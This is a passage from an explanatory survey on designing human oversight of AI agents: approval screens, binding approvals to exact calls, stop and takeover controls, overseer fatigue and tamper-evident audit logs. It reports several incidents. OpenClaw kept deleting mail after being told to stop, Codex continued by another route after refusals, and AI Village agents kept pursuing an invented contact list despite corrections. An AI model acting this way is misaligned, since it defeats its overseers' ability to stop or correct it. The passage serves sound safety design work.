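Unsafe approvals fell by 37 between the first version and the last. Giving people more facts accounted for 27 of these, and arranging the same facts around their effect accounted for the other 10. The benefit of the rearrangement is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. People also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests as the screens grew fuller. Stating the effect didn't help when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, and people approved 7 of 30 such requests with either of the fuller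 screens.

Half the requests in this study were unsafe, so participants had much more reason to stay alert than a manager who sees one bad invoice a year. The summary sentence can also be wrong or absent. In a separate test, the tracking software detected 107 of 120 violations, and nobody has tested whether people would notice an incorrect summary.

### Tying the answer to one exact call

A clear request protects the manager only if the software runs the exact call the manager approved. If the software records only that the manager approved "the printer's invoice", the agent could change the account number after the click and pay without asking again.

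Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Governed Agent Architecture for Natural-Language Dashboard Generation over Enterprise DataBrain*, prevent this in a system that answers business questions by querying a company's database and drawing charts. Approval works like this:

1. The model proposes a call, for instance a particular database query.
2. The software pauses and computes a fingerprint of the tool's name and arguments, written in a standard form. It uses SHA-256, a function that turns any text into a short code. Changing even one digit of the text gives a different code. The software leaves out fields that the model could use to fake a confirmation.
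3. The person approves, and the software stores the approval with the fingerprint.
4. Before running a call, the software computes its fingerprint again and continues only if

   SHA-256(tool, arguments now) = SHA-256(tool, arguments approved)

5. After the call, the software deletes the approval, whether the call succeeded or failed.

If the model changes the query or its date range, the fingerprints no longer match and the person has to approve again. In one test, the agent's first query failed because it contained an invalid identifier, and the agent's corrected query needed a new approval before it could run. Nothing runs if the approval check itself breaks.

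All three deliberate fault tests on approval ended as intended, which shows that the software enforces the match. But Wu and colleagues did no user study, so they can't say whether people read the second request as carefully as the first. An agent that often gets details wrong would produce many second requests. The interface could reduce the reviewer's work by highlighting what has changed since the last approval.

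The same system never automatically repeats a database query that it ran for real, because the first attempt may have worked even if no answer came back. This matters even more for payments. If the connection to the bank fails after the manager clicks "Yes", the next approval request should warn them that the first payment may already have gone through.

A fingerprint covers only what the call contains. If the call names the printer and the payment program looks up the account number in a spreadsheet, someone can edit the spreadsheet after approval without changing the fingerprint. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes storing a snapshot of the whole call for the approver, including the records that its names refer to. The office's fingerprint should therefore cover the account number, and the fingerprint for "python3 setup.py" should cover the contents of the script.

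### More answers than yes and no

In the products that Wang and colleagues examined, the most common approval request offered a yes or no choice, with an option to remember the answer. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the user edit an action before approving it. Devin, a coding agent, lets the user attach comments to a plan.

"Yes, once" should be the ordinary approval. "Always" and "never" create standing rules, so they belong on a separate screen. If the manager chooses "Edit" to correct a wrong amount, the software should check the edited call, show its new details and fingerprint that version.

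"Show me more" should open the invoice and the record of past payments to the supplier. The manager may also want to question the agent, and its reply needs the same label as its other explanations.

An approval request needs to let the user refuse either the proposed action alone or every way of getting the same result. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Trying another route is often useful, such as when the agent can finish the job without sensitive data. But a user who refuses to let an agent read a file of passwords may also mean that it must not obtain the passwords from anywhere else.

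*Agent-First Tool API* describes a design in which the agent receives the approver's reason along with a refusal. The reason helps the agent choose a better alternative, but the model may fail to follow it. So if the manager chooses "Don't pay this bill by any route", the software should also create a deny rule for that invoice in every payment tool.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that the request state what happens if nobody answers, and that the agent pause. The agent can work on other tasks in the meantime, so a slow reply doesn't have to delay all of its work. No button that approves the action should be selected by default, because a manager who presses Enter while writing an email could then release a payment.

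The request also has to interrupt the action. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020) reports an earlier experiment in which 79% of participants heeded a warning that blocked their way to a web page, compared with 13% for a warning displayed beside other content. A small notice in the corner of the screen is therefore a poor way to request approval for a payment.

### Slowing down the click

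Some interfaces make people wait or do something before they can approve. In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues tested several such designs on people recruited online to review games. One game appeared to need extra software, and 2,277 people reached an installation window that named the publisher as either "Microsoft" or "Miicr0s0ft".

A separate experiment, which 872 people finished, tested the designs after heavy repetition. Participants repeatedly clicked "Yes" on the same window, for two and a half minutes in most versions. Then a previously irrelevant line of text changed to an instruction to press "No" to finish early.

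| Design | Installed from "Microsoft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed the changed line at once, after repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain window | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and five-second wait | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the text | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the text | 60% | 32% | 73% |

Strong colours helped people who were seeing the window for the first time, but made almost no difference once they were used to it. Designs that delayed people still worked at that point, though longer delays may not add much. In a further experiment with about 35 people in each group, increasing the wait from five to ten seconds cut approval of an excessive permission from 27% to 19%, but also cut approval of a harmless one from 36% to 24%.

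The repetition experiment had nothing to do with security, and people annoyed by a slow window had an extra reason to look for a way out. *Harder to Ignore?*, a follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, varied the number of repetitions. With the plain window, more repetition cut the share who noticed the change to a third. It also made some of the other designs less effective, but not the two that made people interact with the changed text.

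With practice, the median time for a swipe fell from 37 seconds to under five, but retyping stayed slow, as Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) point out in *Replication*. They repeated part of this research online with 1,236 people, who earned a small bonus for each correct click and lost all their bonuses if they ignored a real warning. Participants made fewer mistakes when money was at stake, and fewer still when the bonuses were larger. A first loss also made people more careful, though the effect was small and possibly brief. People with something to lose may therefore pay more attention than most warning experiments suggest. But answering the warnings was the participants' main job, while a manager answers approval requests in the middle of other work.

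Changing the look of a request helps for a while. *SoK* (2022), a review of phishing research, reports that warnings that vary in appearance eventually lose their effect too. It also describes a test in which people had to wait a few seconds before they could open a link in an email. They fell for fewer phishing messages but worked more slowly. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) reports that brain scans showed an already weaker response the second time people saw a warning, and that attention recovers after a period without warnings.

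Delays and typing therefore suit rare, irreversible actions. Typing part of the account number, rather than the word "CONFIRM", makes the manager look at the detail that, if wrong, could send the money to a thief.

### The June request, rewritten

Suppose the printer's June invoice gives a new account number. The agent has accepted it, and the manager is about to see the request from the start of this section. Each change below should prevent a specific mistake. The account numbers are shortened here, but the real screen should show them in full.

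| Change | New wording | Mistake it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Name the action and its exact details | "Pay €1,840.00 to Marlow Print today. Invoice 2291, account …4417." | Approving a payment without knowing who gets it or how much |
| Show what is different | "New account number. Your last six payments went to …9026." | Paying a thief who has altered an invoice |
| Say whether it can be undone | "You can't cancel this once the bank has it." | Treating the payment like a hotel booking with free cancellation |
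| Give the reason for asking and the rule | "Needs your approval because the account number has changed. Rule: new account details." | Taking the request for a routine one |
| Quote the task | "Your instruction at 9:10: 'Pay this month's invoices.'" | Approving something outside the task |
| Separate the agent's explanation | "The agent's explanation, not checked: 'The printer has changed banks.'" | Mistaking a claim from the invoice for a fact |
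| Replace the answers | "Pay once", "Edit", "Show invoice and past payments", "Don't pay now", "Don't pay this bill by any route" | Creating a permanent permission by accident, or refusing once and having the agent try another way |
| Ask for a typed check | "Call the printer on the number you already have. Type the last four digits of the account number they give you." | Clicking by reflex, or copying a false number from the screen |

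The last change goes further than the designs in the experiments, where people copied text already in front of them. Copying "4417" from the screen would prove only that the manager had read the thief's number. Getting the digits by phone checks them against a source independent of the invoice.

The table omits the dispute with the printer because the software has no record of it. Naming the firm and the invoice number at least gives the manager a chance to remember it. The original request contained nothing the manager could connect with the botched order.

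Eight additions make the message long, so the manager shouldn't see all of them every time. The first three lines and the answers should always be visible, and the rest should be one click away unless something is unusual. When the printer sends an ordinary bill with the usual account number, the request can show only the payment details, "Same account as your last six payments", the line about cancelling and the answers, with no typing required. The manager will then see the longer version rarely enough to notice that it's different.

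## Showing work in progress and handing over control

Most of the agent's work happens between approval requests. When the manager asks it at 9:10 to pay the month's 14 invoices, only two or three requests may appear before lunch. In the meantime the manager needs to know what the agent is doing and how to stop it. A small panel could show this:

> **Task:** "Pay this month's invoices" (your instruction, 9:10)
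>
> **Now:** comparing invoice 6 of 14 with the order. 4 paid, 1 waiting
>
> **Permission mode:** default. You approve payments of €200 or more and all new account numbers
>
> **Waiting for you:** one payment, since 9:32. The agent is working on other invoices
>
> **[Pause]** [Stop] [Take over]

The manager's own words at the top make it easier to notice when the agent has moved on to an unrelated task, such as answering mail. A counter that stays at 6 for twenty minutes suggests that the agent is stuck. The displayed permission mode has to update whenever the mode changes, including when the software changes it, or the manager may act on the old one. The fourth line is needed because an agent waiting for an answer can look just like a busy one. The software should fill in these lines from its settings and the tool calls it has run, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

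### What a stop has to settle

"Pause" holds the agent before its next tool call and keeps its place. "Stop" ends the task. "Take over" gives the remaining work to the manager and keeps the agent out of it. All three buttons have to act on the software that runs the tool calls, because sending the agent a message may not stop it. OpenClaw went on deleting Summer Yue's mail after she sent it messages telling it to stop.

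*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends that reviewers have the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to tools, roll back staged actions and switch to manual work. Without it, they can approve actions but can't really intervene.

A stop also has to reach any helpers the agent has started. If the invoice agent has a helper that emails suppliers, stopping only the main agent could leave the helper telling suppliers about payments that won't be made. Reid and colleagues propose that a shutdown signal pass down to every helper, and that helpers have a time limit in case the signal fails. They also want a permission withdrawn mid-task to interrupt the agents using it. A system that checks permissions only at the start would let those agents continue.

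Then there are the actions already under way. The manager should get a list of them, sorted by how far each one got:

| When the manager presses "Stop" | What the software should do | What is left for the manager |
|---|---|---|
| A payment is waiting for approval | Cancel the request, so that a late "Yes" can't release it | Decide whether to pay by hand |
| A payment has gone to the bank, with no answer yet | Mark it "unknown" and don't send it again | Check with the bank before paying |
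| The bank has made a payment | Show the payee, amount and time | Ask the bank or the payee to return the money |
| The agent has booked a hotel with free cancellation | Show the deadline and offer to cancel | Choose whether to keep the room |
| The agent has moved 40 of 100 emails to the bin | Leave the other 60 and list the 40 | Restore all, some or none |
| A supplier has received a wrong email | Show the exact text | Send a correction |

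Only the emails in the bin can be restored exactly. For most of the other actions, "undo" means taking a new action to make up for the old one, which can have its own costs, such as a cancellation fee. The software should therefore not reverse everything automatically when someone presses "Stop".

Reid and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints during long tasks, so that operators can return the agents to the last state known to be good. Restoring the agents doesn't reverse payments they have already made. A restored agent might even pay an invoice again, because its memory dates from before the payment. Restoring a file can also erase changes that a colleague has made since the checkpoint.

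It is easier to keep work provisional until a person accepts it. *BONSAI* (Spinner, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes a workspace in which people and AI agents build data-analysis software together. Each agent works on its own copy of the code, and by default only a person can merge finished work into the main version. Stopping an agent halfway leaves the main version untouched. The office could similarly have the agent prepare payments as drafts at the bank.

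Taking over a task requires more preparation than stopping it. The manager needs the same list of finished and unfinished actions, plus the documents for the next step. When the manager hands the task back, the agent has to read the current state again, because the manager may have paid invoices by hand. The panel should also show which permission mode the agent will resume in.

### The 2018 Uber crash

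Some designs give people far too little time to take over. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat, with instructions to watch the road and take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

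| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency, holds back braking for one second and gives no alert | Looking down |
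| About 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Steers left, at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the car travelled about 19 metres, and nothing showed the operator that she was now the main safeguard. When the second was over, the system still didn't brake hard, because its design allowed hard braking only if that would avoid the collision altogether.

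An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late as well. About 19 minutes earlier, the system had warned the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. To give her three seconds, the car would have had to warn her while it was still unsure what it had detected.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also criticised Uber for doing too little to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that rarely fails. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators and seldom reviewed the video. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

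Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

After the crash, Uber phased out the one-second delay, kept Volvo's braking system on and put a second operator back in the car. It also installed a camera system that alerts operators who look away from the road for several seconds and sends a report to their supervisor. The NTSB said these changes in supervision began to address the problem.

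Office software has an advantage over a car because it can usually hold a payment safely until someone answers, but it should still report doubts early. If the agent finds at 9:20 that an invoice has two different account numbers, it should tell the manager then, not at 16:58, two minutes before the bank's deadline.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

Even people who watch an agent can miss what is happening around it. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied supervision on web pages with manipulative designs, such as a box already ticked to share personal data. They built 16 websites, each with one such design. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised an agent, OpenAI's Operator, on the other eight.

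The supervisors watched a recording of the agent working, with its plan in one panel and the web page in another. They could pause the video. Letting it play counted as approval, and skipping ahead counted as disagreement. Because the supervisors only watched a recording, the study did not test whether people could take control of a running agent.

In Tang and colleagues' figures, people who supervised the agent fell for the manipulation less often in ten of the 16 tasks and more often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it in both conditions. The paper's text overstates the benefit by saying that people were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 tasks when they supervised. The two worse results mean little, since only about 11 people did each task in each condition.

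Some of the benefit probably came from the agent. When Tang and colleagues ran Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the manipulations and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11, a supervisor could do well just by letting the video play, so the other five are a better test of what people add. On these, people working alone avoided the manipulation 33% of the time on average, and supervisors 54%. The difference was largest for settings selected in advance, which 33% of people working alone and 80% of supervisors avoided. Two thirds of the supervisors still missed hidden information.

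Supervisors often avoided a manipulation by ending the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Ending the task is sensible in an experiment, but the manager still has to get the invoices paid.

Supervisors also noticed less manipulation, reporting none in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they worked alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen and missed misleading claims about the others, and two never looked beyond the single browser tab the agent had opened. Tang and colleagues call this attentional tunnelling.

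The split screen made the work harder. Eight participants described switching between the panels and often missing actions as the display changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. This evidence comes from interviews, and the study did not compare the split screen with another layout, so we can't tell how much of the tunnelling the layout caused.

Tang and colleagues suggest marking the agent's actions and reasons on the web page itself, adding a short timeline, and giving people simple pause and undo controls. They also want the agent to be able to start a handover when it is unsure, and the person to be able to start one at any time. They haven't tested these ideas. For the office, the panel could show the option the agent chose alongside the ones it rejected, such as the two cheaper flights.

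### Displays for several agents

A manager of several agents also has to follow what they pass to one another. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request in ordinary prose to a booking agent, which assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had used a form with fields for the departure airport and cabin class, the booking agent would have found them empty and asked for the missing details.

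The same form can help a supervisor. Reid and colleagues recommend a readable summary of each handoff that shows the objective, the sending and receiving agents, the delegated task and the relevant context. A second display, the interaction graph, shows how information flows through the network of agents.

Such displays might have helped in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, one agent invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no such list. A summary that showed each file's source could have exposed the mistake on the first day. The episode also shows that people need a pause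 button, because agents may keep working despite corrections typed into the chat.

BONSAI maps its agents in a three-dimensional scene, where each appears in a "room" that stands for the feature it is building. Colour and shape show the agent's type, and other visual cues show whether it is working, blocked, queued or in review. A person can use a control panel to comment on an agent's work, add a restriction, answer its questions, or pause, redirect or end its task. BONSAI can also briefly delay new agents so that someone can inspect or cancel their work before there is anything to undo.

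The map, handoff summaries and interaction graphs were not tested with users in these two works. Spinner and colleagues used BONSAI themselves to rebuild two data-analysis tools and stepped in through the control panel when agents got stuck, which shows that the controls work for their designers. Reid and colleagues present their displays as proposals. Of the live displays described here, only the split screen has evidence from outside users, much of it unfavourable.

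An office with three agents could use a list instead of a map. The list would show the same statuses, with one line per agent and blocked agents at the top. The number of agents also needs a limit. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum review load for each person and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds it.

### What people wanted after overseeing a grader

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave twelve people with grading experience, in four groups, 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on two exercises with 41 answers each. The participants then discussed the experience of supervising the AI and drew their ideal interfaces on paper.

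Most participants began by re-marking every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this slow and frustrating, and later preferred to focus on unusual answers and students close to failing. Two groups left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers because such buttons drew them back into marking.

Faas and colleagues combined these results with a theory of what makes work satisfying and arrived at twelve considerations. The office examples are additions:

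| Kind of work | Consideration | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills | Mix invoices, bookings and replies in the weekly sample |
| | Meaningful contribution | Put cases that need the manager's knowledge first |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI | Show that the agent often misreads scanned bills |
| | Understanding the role | State whether to check everything or a sample |
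| | Feedback | Show which of the manager's corrections prevented a mistake |
| Autonomous | Choice of timing | Let reviews that aren't urgent wait until the afternoon |
| | Choice of method | Sort by amount, supplier or the agent's confidence |
| Relational | Contact with colleagues | Send an odd invoice to the accountant with a note |
| | Contact with those affected | Show which suppliers are still waiting for money |
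| | Relationship to the AI | Be wary of giving the agent a name and a face |
| Tolerable | Manageable load | Limit the number of reviews in a day |
| | No conflicting roles | Separate finding a mistake from redoing the work |

Some participants wanted the AI to behave like a colleague, and one group drew it as a dancing penguin. Faas and colleagues warn that people can rely too much on a colleague-like AI. Other design considerations can also conflict. For example, a list of unpaid suppliers may give the work meaning but also make the manager feel rushed.

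Nobody built the drawings or measured whether they would help people catch more errors. The advice about accept buttons suits a review of finished work, but a €1,840 payment still needs an explicit yes or no.

### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

The workshop participants were bored and frustrated after 20 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about plant operators, arguing that months of approving an agent's actions all day do lasting damage. They expect people's attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the task to fade, and checking an agent requires all three.

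Autonomous systems pose a danger that older machines didn't, because developers may use approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model. A tired supervisor approves whatever reads smoothly, so the training could reward confident, simplified summaries and make careful checking even rarer, without any developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and do not show that it has happened.

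Their evidence for lasting harm is also indirect. It includes programmers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model, which is a different activity from supervising an agent. Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than at the start, but that is consistent with ordinary tiredness, which may pass after a night's sleep. To show that skill declines, researchers would have to follow the same supervisors for months.

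Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The speed of change is a fair point, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Some participants in Faas and colleagues' study gave up a bad strategy after talking it over.

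Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations and logs would solve only part of the problem, because tired people don't read explanations closely, explanations can be wrong, and a better interface can't shorten a shift or move an unqualified person to another job. The Uber case supports their argument, because the company already had cameras but rarely looked at the video.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that flexible agents will always make some mistakes. They add that training on people's preferences can't solve the problem if the people giving the ratings are worn out. Their reply is weaker against the more modest objection that automated reviewers such as Anthropic's can take over routine checks.

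### Which remedies have evidence

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for developers, who build the agent, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Developers can add friction at important moments, such as by asking people to record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They can also group related actions for review and let software check whatever needs no judgement. Deployers can schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, train them to recognise typical errors and their own fatigue, and have them regularly do the work without AI. They should also stop rewarding speed alone, and avoid putting anyone who benefits from an approval in charge of giving it.

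Mitchell and colleagues don't test any of this themselves. The studies described so far support some of the remedies much better than others:

| Remedy | Tested with people and agents | Carried over or new |
|---|---|---|
| Checks at chosen points in a task | Yes. They saved time in Zhou and colleagues' experiment with simulated agents | |
| Automated check before the person's | Partly. Anthropic's reviewer caught commands that testers approved | |
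| Waiting or typing before approval | No | Worked in experiments with software-installation windows |
| Writing down one's own view first | No | From research on decisions made with AI advice |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | No | From research on fatigue and other automation |
| Regular practice without AI | No | From research on lost skills |
| Training in critical checking | No | Parasuraman and Manzey found that training can't prevent automation bias |
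| Tracking whether people ask for more information when stakes rise | No | New proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |
| Tracking whether the agent's style changes as people tire | No | New proposal by Mitchell and colleagues |

The two studies that involved agents measured time saved and dangerous commands caught, but neither tested whether people stayed alert or kept their skills over months. After the crash, Uber combined several of the older remedies, including a second operator, more training and a four-hour limit in the driver's seat, but the NTSB report gives no measure of how well they worked.

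Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking supervisors is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data against the people it is meant to help. Supervisors who know that quick approvals look bad may wait ten seconds before clicking. People may also dislike the designs that do most to reduce overreliance.

The easiest remedies are worth trying without waiting for better evidence. Once a month, the manager could check five invoices by hand, write down which ones to pay, and only then look at what the agent decided. This takes perhaps half an hour and keeps the manager in practice at reading invoices. The accountant, who is under less pressure to have everything paid by Friday, could approve changes to suppliers' account numbers.

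## Making the audit record complete and readable

In January the firm's accountant has to explain the June payment, which went to an account nobody recognises, and the manager remembers almost nothing about approving it. A log line reading "payment approved by a human" won't help much, because the accountant needs enough detail to reconstruct the decision.

### What to store

| Question | Fields |
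|---|---|
| Who asked? | The person's instruction, the agent's identity, and an ID shared by every entry about the action |
| Who or what decided? | The person, reviewing model or rule, the answer, and how far the answer extends |
| Under which rules? | The permission mode, the version of the rules, and the result of each rule |
| On what evidence? | The exact call, the documents behind it, and what the approver saw |
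| What happened next? | Whether the call ran, what came back, and any later correction |

Software outside the agent should fill in these fields, especially the agent's identity. In the design by Millstone and colleagues, the platform attaches the identity where the agent can't change it, so one agent can't impersonate another.

*No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, software that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy and records each decision. Two details of its records are worth copying. In Oathpost's trial mode, every call runs, and the record includes both what the policy would have decided ("deny") and what took effect ("allow"). An accountant who saw only the "deny" would think the software had stopped a payment that in fact went through. Also, when Oathpost lacks the data to check a rule, it marks the rule "not evaluated" instead of passed.

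*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent's audit duties should grow with its authority. A payment needs the full record, while moving a newsletter to a folder needs only one line.

### The June invoice as data and as a timeline

The office's software could store the payment as three entries, because it must record the decision before the bank acts and can add the outcome only afterwards. The example is invented, and the account numbers and fingerprints are shortened.

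```
{"id": "pay-2291", "entry": "request", "time": "2026-06-12 09:32:05",
 "task": "Pay this month's invoices.", "task_from": "manager",
 "task_time": "2026-06-12 09:10:00", "agent": "invoice-agent",
 "call": {"tool": "payments.create", "payee": "Marlow Print",
          "invoice": "2291", "amount_eur": 1840.00, "account": "...4417"},
 "fingerprint": "7c1e...",
 "evidence": {"invoice": "marlow-2291.pdf", "last_six_paid_to": "...9026"},
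 "mode": "default", "rules_version": "2026-05-28",
 "rule_results": {"over_10000": "no match", "small_known": "no match",
                  "new_account_details": "ask manager"},
 "reviewer": "no objection"}

{"id": "pay-2291", "entry": "decision", "time": "2026-06-12 09:49:42",
 "by": "manager", "answer": "pay once", "fingerprint": "7c1e...",
 "screen": "request-2291-as-shown.html", "seconds_visible": 212,
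 "opened": ["invoice", "past payments"], "typed_check": "4417",
 "reason": "Printer confirmed the new bank by phone."}

{"id": "pay-2291", "entry": "outcome", "time": "2026-06-12 09:49:44",
 "fingerprint": "7c1e...", "bank_answer": "accepted", "amount_eur": 1840.00}
```

The matching fingerprints tie the manager's answer to the exact call that ran. The accountant shouldn't have to read any of this, and should instead see a timeline:

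> **9:10** The manager told the agent, "Pay this month's invoices."  
> **9:32** The agent asked to pay Marlow Print €1,840.00 for invoice 2291, to account …4417. The last six payments went to …9026.  
> **9:32** The automated reviewer did not flag the payment. The software held it because the account number was new (rules of 28 May).  
> **9:46** The request appeared on the manager's screen and stayed there for 3 minutes 32 seconds. The manager opened the invoice and the past payments.  
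> **9:49** The manager typed 4417, chose "Pay once" and gave the reason "Printer confirmed the new bank by phone."  
> **9:49** The bank accepted the payment.

The accountant can find the answer in the timeline, which shows that the printer had apparently changed banks. Each line should link to its stored entry. The wording should come from fixed templates, because a model could make mistakes when summarising the log.

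The entries in an audit record will often come from several programs. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web service where scientists and AI agents run large computations on shared machines. One database held the jobs and their results, while the scheduler tracked which jobs were waiting or stuck, and why. The software merges both sources into a single time-ordered stream. The display groups similar steps under one count and flags any step that has run for at least ten minutes and five times longer than usual. A timeline of office work could likewise show "moved 100 emails to the bin" as one line that opens into a list.

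In one case study, an agent used these records to find three faults that the ordinary text output had hidden in a weather-radar program. After the repairs, all 86 jobs succeeded. The case study doesn't show that an accountant would do as well, because the reader was an agent.

### A hash chain with three entries

Someone with access to the log could change it after the fact. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash is a fingerprint like the one that ties an approval to a call, and each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

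*h*(*i*) = SHA-256( *h*(*i* − 1) followed by entry *i* )

In a toy version of the hash chain, one number stands for each entry: the amount for the request, the seconds on screen for the decision, and the amount again for the outcome. The toy version calculates each new hash by multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from 100.

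| Entry | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1840 | 7 × 100 + 1840 = 2540 | 540 |
| Decision | 212 | 7 × 540 + 212 = 3992 | 992 |
| Outcome | 1840 | 7 × 992 + 1840 = 8784 | 784 |

Suppose someone later changes 212 seconds to 512 to make the check look more thorough. The decision's hash should then be 292, because 7 × 540 + 512 = 4292, but the stored hash is 992. If the editor replaces that hash too, the outcome's hash should be 884, but the stored one is 784. With this toy rule, the editor could avoid detection by entering 1212 seconds, which also gives 992. SHA-256 is designed to make such matches practically impossible to find.

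Someone who edits an entry and recalculates every later hash ends up with a chain that passes the check. To catch this, someone else needs a copy of the last hash. The software could email it to the accountant every evening, and the new chain's hash would then not match the 784 in the accountant's inbox. Edits made before the evening email would still go unnoticed.

The chain also stays valid if someone deletes the newest entries. If the agent pays a bill through a route that nobody logs, there is no entry to check. And the chain can't show that an entry was true when it was written.

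Signatures have similar limits. NovaFabric, the open-source recorder described by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, treats whether a record is intact and whether to trust it as separate questions. A valid signature proves only that the signer had a certain key. If nothing links the key to a known person or organisation, NovaFabric labels the signer's identity "self-asserted".

### When the log itself fails

If the disk fills up or the database crashes just as the agent is about to act, the software can either stop the action or carry on without a complete record.

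Oathpost's decision service saves each decision before sending it, and sends an error if it can't save. Shaw tested this with 13 kinds of fault, including a crashed database, a cut connection and full storage. An independent program compared every answer that clients received with the stored chain of decisions. Across 70 runs, five of them without a fault, clients sent 155,946 requests and received 125,112 decisions. None of these decisions was missing from the chain or appeared twice, and every entry matched a real request.

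To make sure the checking program could detect a loss, Shaw changed a setting so that the database confirmed entries before they were safely on disk. Crashes then erased seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each of five runs, but every chain still passed verification.

The faults produced some misleading entries. The chain contained decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two seconds a client normally waits. An entry that reads "allowed" therefore doesn't prove that the action happened. If the office's record has no outcome entry, the timeline should read "Allowed. No record of whether the bank paid."

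Saving the record first took about 45% of the server's time per decision at low load, or 12.9 of 28.6 milliseconds. Over five repetitions, one customer could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, while 99% of answers arrived within half a second. An office with 14 invoices a month would never notice the delay, but it would notice that the service refused nearly every request during most of the 20-second faults. A slow database was almost as bad. With an extra 100 milliseconds on each exchange, about one decision a second got through, out of 30 requested.

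Shaw built both Oathpost and the tests, ran everything on one laptop, and did not test power cuts. Oathpost's default is laxer than the paper's title suggests. When no decision arrives, the agent's side of the software lets the call run and saves a "gap marker", a note that it ran without one. An administrator has to choose the strict setting. In a further test with 17,810 calls, no call under the strict setting ran without recorded permission.

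When Wu and colleagues' system for querying a company database fails to write an audit entry, it notes the error in the run's history and continues. They reason that a logging failure shouldn't determine a business decision. Approvals still fail closed. In their one test of a failed audit entry, a harmless action ran and the error appeared in the history. The choice is reasonable there because the agent can't change the company's data and a person approves each real query, but lost entries may go unnoticed. Shaw cites a gateway for AI traffic whose first audit queue silently lost data in everyday use.

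NovaFabric uses both approaches. By default, a fault in its recorder never stops the agent. But since version 0.107, nobody can bypass its two-person check unless the software writes the bypass to the audit log.

The office could divide actions in the same way. Payments, outgoing mail, permanent deletions and changes to the rules should wait until the log works again. Reading invoices, sorting mail and writing drafts can continue if the software saves a gap marker and shows a warning. The "Stop" button has to work even when the log is down.

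### One policy at four checkpoints

An agent's actions can reach the policy by several routes, and each route can lose something. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, sent the same test cases through four places where Oathpost can check an agent:

- a wrapper inside the agent's own code;
- a gateway in front of its tools;
- a proxy on its network connection;
- a hook that a coding agent runs before each tool call.

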